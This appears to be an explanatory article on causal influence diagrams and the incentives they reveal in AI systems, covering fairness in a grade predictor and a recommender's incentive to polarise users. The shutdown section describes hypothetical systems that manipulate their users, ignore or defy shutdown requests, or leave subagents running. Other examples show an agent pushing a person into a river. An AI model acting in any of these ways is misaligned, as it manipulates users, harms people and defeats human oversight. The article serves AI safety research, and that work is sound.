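# Agent Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams

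## Causal influence diagrams and the questions asked of them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for what an agent observes, what it decides, what counts as its reward and whatever else matters to the outcome, and its arrows stand for cause and effect. An agent here is any system that chooses so as to maximise a stated objective, such as a trained classifier or a pilot. From 2019 on, researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford used these diagrams to work out how an agent will tend to behave from its objective and surroundings, with little knowledge of its inner workings. They assume only that the agent is good at obtaining its reward.

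The designer of an AI system must choose its objective, and an objective that looks harmless may reward behavior nobody wanted. The designer therefore needs to know whether the best-scoring policy will depend on a sensitive attribute, such as an applicant's race, and whether it will try to influence something it should leave alone. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the central paper on the subject, examines these questions using two hypothetical systems.

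### A grade predictor and a content recommender

A university predicts its applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. It wants accurate predictions, and it does not want the predictor to treat students differently by gender or race. In the diagram, arrows run from race to high school, from high school to education, and from education to grade. The predictor takes the applicant's high school and gender as inputs, so each has an arrow into the decision, *predicted grade*. Grade and predicted grade together determine accuracy, which is the utility. Gender has no other arrow because the example assumes that it does not affect performance in this hypothetical cohort. The example also assumes that race affects performance only through the high school. A cohort that did not fit these assumptions would need a different graph.

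The content recommender chooses posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. Its designers are happy for it to match posts to the user's interests, but they do not want it to show polarising posts in order to make the user's clicks more predictable. In the diagram, the user's original opinions have an arrow into a model of those opinions, which the recommender uses to choose the posts. The posts and the original opinions both affect the user's influenced opinions, and clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions. The posts therefore affect clicks directly and also by changing the user's opinions. The second effect worries the designers.

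*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a post by the researchers, lists the questions they ask about these diagrams. What would the agent benefit from knowing before it decides (value of information)? Which changes in its environment does an optimal agent respond to (response incentive)? What would the agent benefit from controlling (value of control), and which of those things can it control (instrumental control incentive)?

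### From structural functions to policies

All but one of these questions concern what would happen if something were otherwise, and ordinary probabilities do not settle that. The researchers therefore build on the structural causal model, or SCM, of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM has four parts:

- a set of variables of interest;
- a background noise variable for each of them, standing for everything the model leaves out;
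- a function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from its own noise and from its parents, the variables with arrows into it;
- a probability distribution over the noise variables, which are independent of one another.

The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness in the model comes from the noise. Their dependencies contain no cycles, so drawing the noise once and applying the functions in order determines the value of every variable.

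An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. The *potential response* W_x is the value a variable W takes under this intervention.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a sprinkler and a lawn to show how intervening on a variable differs from observing it. The sprinkler is on half the time. It is on and the grass is healthy with probability 0.45, it is off and the grass is unhealthy with probability 0.45, and each of the other two combinations has probability 0.05. Someone who sees healthy grass should therefore put the probability that the sprinkler is on at 0.45/0.5, or 90%. If they instead lay healthy turf, an intervention written do(healthy = 1), they should leave the probability at 50%, because the grass does not affect the sprinkler.

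Functions are needed, rather than just probabilities with causal arrows, because two models can give the same predictions for every intervention but different answers about a particular case. Carey illustrates this with two models of the lawn (the proportions here differ slightly from those in the thesis, so that the predictions match exactly). In the "contrary" model, 90% of lawns thrive only with water, and 10% thrive only without it. In the "hardy" model, 80% thrive only with water, 10% thrive regardless and 10% fail regardless. In both models, turning the sprinkler on yields healthy grass 90% of the time, and turning it off yields healthy grass 10% of the time, so no experiment on sprinklers alone could tell them apart. But the models differ on whether a lawn that is in fact healthy would be healthy with the sprinkler on. The hardy model gives a probability of 100%, while the contrary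 model gives 90%, since one healthy lawn in ten is healthy only because nobody watered it. The definition of a response incentive depends on this kind of comparison, namely whether the decision would have been different with the noise held fixed.

A causal influence diagram (CID) models an agent's decisions using a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are decision nodes, utility nodes, and structure nodes, which cover everything else. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means that the agent observes the variable when making the decision. Any other arrow represents direct causation.

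A *structural causal influence model* (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds to the graph a noise variable for every node, a distribution over the noise, and a function for every node except the decisions. Variables take finitely many values, and utilities are real numbers. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed much the same object in 2002 as a "functional influence diagram". The agent supplies the missing function, called the *policy*, which computes the decision from the observations and the decision's own noise. This noise allows the agent to randomise. Once a policy is in place, every variable has a function, so the SCIM is an ordinary SCM, and interventions and potential responses are defined as before. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected total utility.

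Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that has three variables: posts D, either political or apolitical; the user's opinion O, which depends on D; and clicks U, which depend on both. They don't specify the functions, so the ones used here are invented. Random noise makes half of all users excitable, and political posts anger only excitable users. An angry user clicks three times and a calm user once. Always showing apolitical posts then has an expected utility of 1, and always showing political posts has 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so the political policy is optimal. Under that policy, an excitable user's opinion O is angry, but the potential response O_d, with d set to apolitical, is calm.

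The main results cover diagrams with a single decision. Such diagrams can represent supervised learning, where the decision is a prediction, and bandit problems, where the agent picks among options with uncertain payoffs. They can also represent sequential tasks if one treats the choice of a whole policy as the single decision.

### d-separation

An observation can help an agent only if it carries information about the utility beyond what the agent already has. We can often tell from the graph whether it can, using a test called d-separation, which Thomas Verma and Pearl published in 1988. The test considers the paths between two variables, given a set Z of variables whose values are known. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Whether Z blocks a path depends on the pattern of arrows at each node along it.

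A *chain* is the simplest pattern. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) borrow an example from Pearl in which a burglar can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company (burglar → alarm → call). Knowing the middle node blocks the chain, so someone who already knows whether the alarm rang can't forecast the call any better by learning about the burglar.

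In a *fork*, the middle node is a common cause. The grade predictor's graph contains education ← high school → predicted grade. Across all applicants, good education and high predictions may well go together, because the school affects both. Among applicants from one school, that connection disappears, so knowing the middle node blocks a fork too.

A *collider*, by contrast, blocks a path unless Z contains the middle node or one of its descendants. For example, a small earthquake can also set off the alarm, which gives burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Burglars and earthquakes are independent as long as nobody knows anything about the alarm. Once the alarm is known to have rung, they become dependent, because a report of an earthquake would explain the alarm and make a burglar less likely. The call from the security company, a descendant of the alarm, has a similar effect because it is evidence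 that the alarm rang.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every model with that graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent given Z in almost all such models, as Christopher Meek showed in 1995.

### What a graph can exclude

A graph specifies which variables each function may take as inputs, but not the functions themselves, so, strictly, an incentive is a property of a model. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, and a *graphical criterion* is a rule for deciding this from the graph alone. The criterion is *sound* if, whenever it excludes an incentive, no model with that graph has it, and *complete* if, whenever it doesn't exclude an incentive, some model with that graph has it. No sound rule based on the graph alone can exclude more than a complete criterion does, so excluding more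 requires knowing something about the functions.

Carey gives a minimal case, O → D → U, in which an agent observes O, makes decision D and receives utility U. The only path from O to U runs through D, so O is independent of U given D. The agent therefore loses nothing by ignoring O and always making the single decision with the highest expected utility. This holds for any functions and probabilities.

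Now suppose that O also has an arrow into U. Let O be the toss of a fair coin and D a guess at how it landed, with a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that sees the coin can expect a utility of 1, and an agent that does not can expect 0.5, so the observation is worth 0.5. But the arrow from O to U allows utility to depend on the coin without requiring it to, so the same graph also fits a game where guessing "heads" gives a utility of 1 however the coin lands, and there the observation is worth nothing.

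Every graph is compatible with a model in which utilities are constant. In that model every policy is optimal, including one that always makes the same decision, so no incentive of any kind arises. A graph can therefore rule out an incentive but can never prove that one is present. This is useful to a designer, because when a graph rules out an incentive, the conclusion holds for every model compatible with that graph. The conclusion may be false, however, if the graph omits an arrow that exists in the world.

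### Why the arrows must be causal

Older work on influence diagrams did not require every arrow to be causal. Under the condition that David Heckerman and Ross Shachter set out in the 1990s, a diagram had to be causally correct only about the effects of the decision. Arrows upstream of the decision could point either way, provided the diagram gave the right probabilities. This is enough for comparing the expected utility of policies but not for analyzing most incentives, as Everitt and colleagues show with pairs of diagrams that have identical probabilities under every policy.

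In one pair, the true diagram has an arrow from Y to X and the rival diagram reverses it. Suppose that in the true diagram Y is 0 or 1 with equal chance, X copies Y, and the agent sees X and earns 1 if its decision D matches X. In the rival diagram, X is the coin flip and Y copies it. In both, X and Y always agree, each is 1 half the time, and the optimal policy is to choose D = X. Suppose Y is then set to 1 when it would have been 0. In the true diagram, X changes too, and so does the decision, so every optimal policy responds to Y. In the rival diagram, nothing else changes. If Y were race and X a school, someone using the rival diagram would miss the decision's dependence on race, and no record of applicants and decisions, however long, would show which diagram was right.

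Of the four concepts, only value of information has a criterion that also holds for influence diagrams with non-causal arrows. This is because it depends on what the agent could learn, and probabilities are enough to determine that.

### From decision aid to prediction

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make better decisions. Work on agent incentives instead uses them to predict what a system will do once someone has optimised it. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues defined two incentives. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if it could do better by seeing the variable before it decides, and an intervention incentive if it could do better by setting the variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that these definitions cover things the agent has no way to bring about. A chess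 program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could cause one, and a pilot would have an observation incentive for the altitude even with the sensors broken beyond repair. The objection is sound if the definitions are meant to explain what shapes behaviour, and Carey and colleagues answered it with control and response incentives, which cover only what the agent can affect or react to. The 2019 definitions are still useful because they identify what a designer should guard in case the system later gains access to it. The 2021 AAAI paper combined the two preprints and kept both kinds of incentive. It gave the 2019 pair their older names, value of information and value of control, and renamed the control incentive the instrumental control incentive. In June 2025 a rewritten and extended version of the 2020 preprint appeared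 as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, with Chris van Merwijk as a new author and side effects among the added topics.

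## What an optimal agent would use and respond to

An agent may observe a good deal that it has no use for. One way to find out what it needs is to take away an observation and see whether the best achievable result gets worse. Write V*(M) for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a model M. An observation X is *material* if deleting its information link lowers that maximum:

V*(M without X → D) < V*(M)

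Materiality depends on the functions in the model, but the graph alone can sometimes rule it out. Let Pa^D be the decision's observations, and U^D the utility nodes that the decision can affect. X is a *nonrequisite* observation if

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

where ⊥ stands for d-separation. In other words, someone who knew the decision and every other observation could learn nothing more about the utility from X. Any other observation is *requisite*. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon proposed this test in 1998.

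In the grade predictor, the high school is requisite because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy stays open. Gender is nonrequisite because every path from it to accuracy is blocked. One path runs through the predicted grade, and knowing the predicted grade blocks it. Another is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but knowing the high school blocks the path at the next node.

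Everitt and colleagues prove that some optimal policy ignores all the nonrequisite observations at once. This doesn't follow just from being able to ignore each observation separately. For example, an agent that sees two clocks that always agree can ignore either one, but not both. The graphical test counts both clocks as requisite, because each has an open path to the utility through the unobserved time. The example also shows that a requisite observation need not be material.

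The same test extends to variables the agent does not observe. Such a variable X has positive *value of information* if it is material in the model with a link X → D added. This value is the gain in the best achievable expected utility from adding the link. X must not be a descendant of the decision, since the agent would then have to see a consequence of its choice before choosing. Under the graphical criterion in Theorem 9 of the 2021 paper, a diagram with one decision admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite once the link is added.

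### Why dependence is not enough

Soundness follows from d-separation, which guarantees independence. Proving completeness requires more than showing dependence. If X is not d-separated from the utility, then the two are dependent in some model, but knowing X need not raise the best achievable expected utility in that model. Suppose an agent chooses between a payment of 1 and a payment of 2, and X determines whether it also gets a bonus of 5 whichever it chooses. Its utility depends heavily on X, but it should take the 2 whatever X is.

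The proof must therefore construct, for every graph in which X is requisite, a model in which X is material. For example, let S₀ and S₁ be independent fair coins with values −1 and 1, and let the utility be S₁ × D, so that the agent gets a utility of 1 if its decision D matches S₁ and −1 otherwise. The agent observes O = S₀ × S₁ and W = S₀. Neither observation helps alone, but their product W × O equals S₁, so an agent with both can always get 1. Without W, its expected utility is 0. On the graph, the path W ← S₀ → O ← S₁ → U is open because the agent observes the collider O. The general proof chains together as many such colliders as the path contains.

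Nielsen and Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999. Their criterion conditions on all the decision's observations, including X, but not on the decision itself. Taken literally, it is unsound, because a variable already in the known set is d-separated from everything. It would exclude the high school, the grade predictor's only useful input. Everitt and colleagues also found a gap in the argument, which showed that the utility could depend on X but not that knowing X could raise its expected value. After the 2019 preprint appeared, two 2020 papers, one by Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim and the other by Lee and Bareinboim, independently proved the completeness result.

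### Response incentives

A variable can shape a decision even though the agent would gain nothing by seeing it, because its influence arrives through something the agent already sees. The response incentive covers such cases. A policy *responds* to X if, for some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the noise,

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to interventions on X. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, the agent cannot adapt its policy to these interventions.

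Carey and colleagues illustrate response incentives with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. Student illness would matter, but the lecturer cannot learn of it in time. The lecturer has read the reviews of a recent paper, but they don't affect the test. The number of graduate students in the class is both known and relevant, so it is the only one of the three variables with a response incentive.

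The *minimal reduction* of a diagram is the graph that remains after deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations. According to Theorem 12, a single-decision diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision D.

To see why the criterion is sound, suppose there is no such path. Some optimal policy uses only requisite observations, so the deleted links don't affect it. Interventions have effects only along arrows, and no route from X to the decision remains, so the decision stays the same for every setting of the noise. One optimal policy that does not respond is enough to rule out the incentive. To show that the criterion is also complete, Everitt and colleagues reuse the model with the coins, placing X upstream of W so that an intervention on X can erase the key.

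### The grade predictor in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An applicant's race is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their high school is also 0 or 1, and it matches their race with probability 0.9. The grade equals the school, and the utility is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

When the predictor sees the high school, the only optimal policy is to predict the grade that goes with it, which gives an accuracy of 1. Seeing race as well could not improve this, so race has no value of information. Race does have a response incentive, because changing an applicant's race would change the school, and therefore the prediction, for at least some applicants. How many depends on how race and noise determine the school. If the noise determines whether the school matches the applicant's race or is the opposite, every prediction flips. If instead 80% of applicants follow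 their race and 10% go to each school regardless, only 80% of predictions flip, although school still matches race with probability 0.9.

If the high school is hidden, the predictor sees only gender, which is unrelated to grades in this example, and its accuracy falls to 0.5. Race no longer has a response incentive, since always predicting the same grade is optimal. But race now has value of information, because observing it would raise accuracy by 0.4, to 0.9. Gender has neither value of information nor a response incentive in either design.

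So the two concepts can give opposite results. Race has a response incentive exactly when it has no value of information. If the designer has hidden the high school, the 0.4 is how much the predictor would gain from any leak that revealed race.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different. Formally, a policy π is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute A if

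Pr_π(D_a′ = d | pa^D, a) = Pr_π(D = d | pa^D, a)

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and every combination of observations pa^D that can occur with a. The conditioning picks out applicants as they actually are, with their actual school. The subscript a′ then changes their race and lets the consequences run through the model, so the school may change too.

Theorem 14 shows that, in a model with one decision, a response incentive on A makes every optimal policy counterfactually unfair with respect to A. Without that incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair. One direction of the proof needs an extra step, because a policy that randomises can keep the same probabilities when A changes while still changing the decision for particular people. The proof replaces such a policy with one that always picks the first, in some fixed order, of the decisions the original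 policy might have taken. The new policy is still optimal and does not respond to A.

Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a policy can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if that attribute is an ancestor of the decision. Gender and race are both ancestors of the decision in the grade predictor example, but under the response incentive criterion the predictor has an incentive to be unfair only with respect to race.

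The theorem is about what optimality requires, so the absence of an incentive does not make a particular predictor fair. With the high school hidden, every policy in the example is right half the time, so even one that predicts high grades for men and low grades for women is optimal. The redesign ensures only that a fair policy is no less accurate than an unfair one, and someone must still choose a fair policy.

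### Is hiding the high school a good remedy?

Everitt and colleagues propose hiding the high school because this cuts the path from race to the predicted grade. In the numerical example, hiding it makes the predictor no better than chance. A real predictor would have other inputs and lose less, but because the high school is both correlated with race and informative about grades, hiding it still removes useful information along with the correlation.

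The other inputs can bring back the response incentive on race. Suppose the application form includes a postcode that matches race with probability 0.8, independently of how race affects the choice of school. Predicting the grade from the postcode is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the predictor will use it. If race affects postcode, there is again a response incentive on race, which a designer would miss if their diagram lacked the arrow from race to postcode. If a common cause links race and postcode instead, intervening on race doesn't change the postcode, and the predictor counts as counterfactually fair even though its predictions differ by race just as much. Everitt, Fox and colleagues say it is still an open question when a system will use one variable as a proxy for another.

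A different objection is that some effects of a sensitive attribute may be acceptable. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, rejected female applicants to its graduate programmes more often than male ones, in large part because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, hold that an effect of gender through the choice of department is not unfair. Kusner and colleagues reach a similar judgement, provided that the applicant really controls the choice. Under the original definition, however, an admissions policy with this effect would be counterfactually unfair.

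Chiappa and Gillam therefore change the attribute only along the pathways judged unfair and ask whether the decision would stay the same. If every path counts as unfair, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out. The approach is also an alternative to hiding inputs. Suppose an unfair test lowers the score of every member of one group by five points. Their method would in effect add the five points back and use the corrected score, which keeps the test's information about the individual. But the method requires estimating the functions, whereas the incentive criteria need only the graph.

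It also requires someone to decide which paths are fair and to measure them correctly. At Berkeley, an unrecorded factor might have influenced both the department people chose and their chance of admission. The department would then be a collider between gender and that factor, so comparing men with women within one department would include an association that isn't an effect of gender. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), earlier work had not definitively answered whether the admissions were fair if there were unobserved factors like this.

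### Unfairness that the predictor adds

Even a path that looks fair can carry an unfair effect after training. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model trained to predict human scores of job applicants from their degrees alone. Maths and statistics are equally valuable, and reviewers give each a 5, but they unfairly add a point for men and deduct one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and women 80% of the statisticians. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average score for each degree, which is 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. Although the model never sees gender, it predicts lower scores for statisticians because more of them are women, and this effect follows the path from gender through degree that an auditor might have approved.

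Here the bias was in the labels, meaning the scores from which the model learned. To measure what a predictor adds of its own, Ashurst and colleagues compare the gap between groups in the predictions Ŷ with the gap in the labels Y:

|E(Ŷ | a₁) − E(Ŷ | a₀)| − |E(Y | a₁) − E(Y | a₀)|

They call this the *introduced total variation*. In one example, 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants have a maths degree, and the rest have statistics degrees. 51% of mathematicians pass a hiring test, against 49% of statisticians, so the actual pass rates for men and women differ by 0.012. A model that must predict "pass" or "fail", and loses a point for each error, will pass every mathematician and fail every statistician, so its predicted pass rates differ by 0.6. If the model instead reports probabilities and is scored by squared error, it outputs 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians,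 which adds nothing to the gap.

A graph admits an incentive to introduce such variation if and only if some requisite input is d-connected to (not d-separated from) the sensitive attribute. This condition is easier to meet than the one for a response incentive, because it requires only a correlation rather than a directed path. Under losses such as squared error, for which the expected label is an optimal prediction, the incentive also requires that the attribute be missing from the inputs and that the graph admit value of information for it. Giving the predictor the attribute therefore removes the incentive under these losses.

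This conflicts with the advice to hide information. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of a music course in which men and women do equally well in the final test, but an initial test fails 10% of talented women and no talented men. Under squared error, a model given only the initial result introduces a gap of 0.04 between men and women. If the model is also given gender, it can correct for the test's bias, and the gap disappears. Women who failed the initial test then score 0.14 instead of 0.10, while women who passed it drop from 0.905 to 0.903 and may reasonably resent it.

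The corrected model also responds to gender, since a man with the same pass would get 0.907. It is therefore counterfactually unfair, and it closes the gap between the groups by treating them differently. Removing the response incentive would require hiding the initial test as well. A designer has to decide which kind of fairness matters before the graph can help.

An incentive that a graph admits may not arise in a particular model with that graph. Ashurst and colleagues sampled 1,000 random six-node models that met each of their two criteria. Introduced variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models with the pass-or-fail loss and in 16% of those with the better-behaved loss. Random models are a poor guide to how often this would happen with real data.

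### Responding to a shutdown instruction

The designer of a system with an off switch wants the system to respond to a shutdown instruction. If the graph excludes a response incentive on that instruction, some optimal policy ignores it. This can happen even when the system's objective is to serve the user. If the instruction matters only as evidence of what the user wants, and the system already observes this, then the instruction is nonrequisite and the system can ignore it and perform just as well.

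A response incentive on the instruction is still much weaker than obedience. It requires only that some change in the instruction should change the decision in some circumstances, and it leaves open in which direction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

where H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 means that the system, along with any subagents it has created, has shut down. One of their examples is a chatbot that can manipulate its user. Under one policy, it first manipulates the user and then does the opposite of whatever the user asks. It responds to every change in the instruction, and it never obeys. Conversely, a system that always shuts down is obedient without responding to anything. And because Carey and Everitt separate the decision to shut down from the shutdown itself, a system may respond correctly and still fail to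 stop, for instance if it has created subagents that carry on.

The same difficulty affects cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which the system treats human behaviour as evidence about the human's values. This gives the system a reason to respond to instructions, and it follows them if the human gives optimal ones. But if its initial beliefs about those values are wrong, which is when people most need an instruction to work, it may give the instruction too little weight and continue what it was doing.

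Obedience alone does not protect the user either, since the user may fail to ask for shutdown. Carey and Everitt add two conditions. The user must be *vigilant*, requesting shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the system continue has lower expected utility than stopping it. The system must be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down never has negative expected utility, which prevents it from making itself indispensable. A policy that is obedient and cautious and ensures vigilance is *shutdown instructable*, and they prove that its expected utility for the user is at least zero. Vigilance and obedience ensure that the system stops whenever continuing would be worse, so the policy does at least as well on average as always shutting down, which caution ensures has an expected utility of at least zero. Carey and Everitt concede that the constant supervision this requires may be impractical.

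## What an agent would gain by controlling, and what it can control

The worry about the content recommender is how its posts affect users. To find out which variables an agent might try to change, it helps to start by generously assuming that the agent could set any variable in the diagram however it chose.

### Value of control

Everitt and colleagues let the agent replace the function for a variable X with any other function g that takes the same inputs. X has positive *value of control* if this raises the highest expected utility that the agent can reach:

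max_π E_π(U) < max_{π,g} E_π(U_g)

Here U is the total utility, and U_g is the total utility after g replaces X's own function. The value of control is the difference between the two sides.

Choosing a function for X gives the agent more than choosing a fixed value would, which matters when X carries information. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who reads the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that sun and rain are equally likely and the forecast is right 70% of the time. Mr Jones gets a utility of 1 if he waters before sun or holds off before rain, and 0 otherwise. If he follows the forecast, his expected utility is 0.7. Fixing the forecast at "sun" would make it useless and lower his expected utility to 0.5. Making it always match the weather would raise his expected utility to 1, so control of the forecast is worth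 0.3.

The graphical criterion, Theorem 16, uses the diagram's minimal reduction, which is the graph without the information links from nonrequisite observations. A diagram with one decision admits positive value of control for X exactly when one can follow the arrows of this reduced graph from X to some utility node. For example, Mr Jones also notices whether his newspaper has arrived. The newspaper could affect the grass only through his decision, and he can ignore it without loss, so he would gain nothing by controlling it.

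To see why the criterion is sound, suppose there is no such path. Replacing X's function gives a new model with the same graph, and in that model some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. Under this policy X cannot affect the utility, so the policy achieves the same expected utility with X's original function. The agent could therefore do equally well without controlling X.

The completeness proof needs two models because control can benefit the agent in two ways. If the path from X to the utility avoids the decision, control can change the utility directly. In the model for this case, X is 0 and each later variable on the path copies the one before it, so setting X to 1 raises the utility by 1. If the path runs through the decision, control can benefit the agent by making an observation more informative, as with the forecast. For this case, the proof reuses the model with the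 coins, in which the agent needs both O and W in order to match S₁, but with W = X × S₀. While X is 0, W is always 0 and the agent's expected utility is at most 0. Setting X to 1 restores the original model, where the agent can always get 1.

### What the agent can reach

In the recommender's diagram, every variable other than the posts has a directed path to clicks, and the minimal reduction is the same as the original graph. The diagram therefore admits value of control for all of them, including the user's original opinions. A recommender might well get more clicks if its users' original opinions were easier to cater to. But users form those opinions before they see any posts, so the recommender's choice of posts cannot influence them.

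Value of control therefore overstates what an agent will try to do, as Carey and colleagues objected about the chess program. In their lecture example, putting the lecture online affects attendance, which affects test results, but not who falls ill. The lecturer therefore has both a reason and the means to control attendance.

The *instrumental control incentive* covers only such variables. Its definition uses a nested potential response, which takes two steps to compute. First find X_d, the value that X would take if the decision were d. Then set X to that value, keep the actual decision and the noise as they are, and compute the total utility, written U_{X_d}. Given the observations pa^D, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

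E_π*(U_{X_d} | pa^D) ≠ E_π*(U | pa^D)

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the second copy stays at the choice the optimal policy makes and changing the first to d changes the expected utility, then the decision's effect through X matters.

The 2021 definition does not specify which d to use. The 2020 version by Carey and colleagues requires only that the two sides differ for some alternative decision d. This is the reading that makes sense, because if they had to differ for every d, no variable could have the incentive. Some optimal policy always makes one definite choice for each set of observations, and if d is that choice, X_d is the same as X and the two sides are equal.

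Theorem 18 states that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. In the first case, X_d equals X for every value of the noise, and in the second, the value of X does not change the utility. Either way, the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive and the criterion is sound. The criterion is complete because any graph with such a path allows a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and each later variable on the path copies the one before it. The only optimal decision in this model is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Setting X to the value it would have under decision 0 makes every later variable on the path 0, including the utility.

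In the recommender's diagram, only influenced opinions and clicks satisfy the criterion. The designers want the recommender to pursue clicks, so the problem is the influenced opinions.

Everitt and colleagues call the incentive a refinement of value of control. This is true of graphs, since any graph that admits the incentive on X also admits value of control for X. But a particular model can have the incentive without value of control. In the copying model just described, the agent's utility depends entirely on its control of X, but it already sets X exactly as it likes, so further control would not increase its utility.

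### A polarising post in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender shows either an inert post (D = 0) or a polarising one (D = 1). The post determines the user's opinion O, so O = D, where O = 1 means polarised. The recommender's score is U = 2O − D. It gains two points if the user is polarised and loses one for showing the polarising post, which is less appealing in itself.

| Post | Opinion | Score | Can it occur? |
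|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | Unchanged | 0 | Yes |
| Polarising | Polarised | 1 | Yes |
| Polarising | Unchanged | −1 | No |
| Inert | Polarised | 2 | No |

Only the first two rows can occur, so the optimal decision is the polarising post, which scores 1. To test for the incentive, we keep that post but set the opinion to what it would be under the inert post. The score drops to −1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

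The designers cannot easily stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can change the recommender's reward. Suppose they score each post using the opinion the user would have had after seeing the inert post, which is 0. The score becomes U = −D, so the optimal decision is the inert post, which leaves the user's opinion unchanged.

Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign of this kind. The recommender's reward becomes the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of the number of actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions no longer raises the reward, because no arrow leads from influenced opinions to predicted clicks. The recommender still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that suit the user.

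The redesign depends on how the click model is trained. If the training data came from users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, the model's predictions may include the extra clicks gained by shifting them. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own. Carey and colleagues warn that if the recommender still has an incentive to control a close proxy for opinion, it may make the same choices as before.

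### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turn this redesign into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of an environment *delicate* if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political opinions are an example. A designer may have no defensible way to rank them, so cannot simply reward the recommender for producing the right ones. Removing the recommender's incentive to influence opinions avoids the need for a ranking.

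The designer first picks a default action ā. Let Z be the delicate variable and Z_ā the value it would take under that default. A *path-specific objective* scores an action by how much it changes utility relative to the default, counting only effects that do not pass through Z. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this score equals, up to a constant, the utility of the action with Z held at Z_ā. In the example above, Z is the opinion, the default is the inert post, and the objective is −D. An agent that optimizes this objective behaves as if no path led from its decision to Z, so Theorem 18 rules out the incentive.

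The agent can still take the delicate variable into account. In one of their examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes them into the river and earns 10. If the objective instead holds the person's position at its current value, pushing them doesn't count as clearing the way, so the agent takes the long path. But if the person has already fallen in by accident, their current position is in the river, and the agent takes the short path.

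The choice of default matters, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate Z_ā. They consider simulating how Z would develop under a policy the designer trusts the most principled. A designer who cannot do that can use a rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its present value, as the 2021 redesign does with its frozen preference model. Whichever method the designer uses, the estimate must not depend on the agent's own action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

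They tried all three in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, since a recommender can change preferences as a side effect without an incentive to do so.

### Clicks that nobody can observe

To score the polarising post as −1, the designer must know how a user with an unchanged opinion would react to it. No such user exists in the example, because seeing the post changes the user's opinion. Carey calls such reactions hypothetical clicks. They combine the actual post with the opinion the user would have had after seeing something else. If opinions shift only gradually, a user's reaction to the first post is close to the hypothetical one, which supports the suggestion to train the click model on posts offered individually.

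The problem gets harder over several steps. Suppose good recommendations make users more loyal, and loyal users visit more often. Their visits bring clicks, which the designer wants to count, but also expose them to more posts that shape their opinions. To compute the objective, the designer must count clicks using the loyalty that the actual posts produced, and work out opinions using the loyalty that the default posts would have produced. No experiment can give one user both levels of loyalty. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when a variable must take two values in this way. Further assumptions can make the effect identifiable, and a designer with a full simulator can compute it directly.

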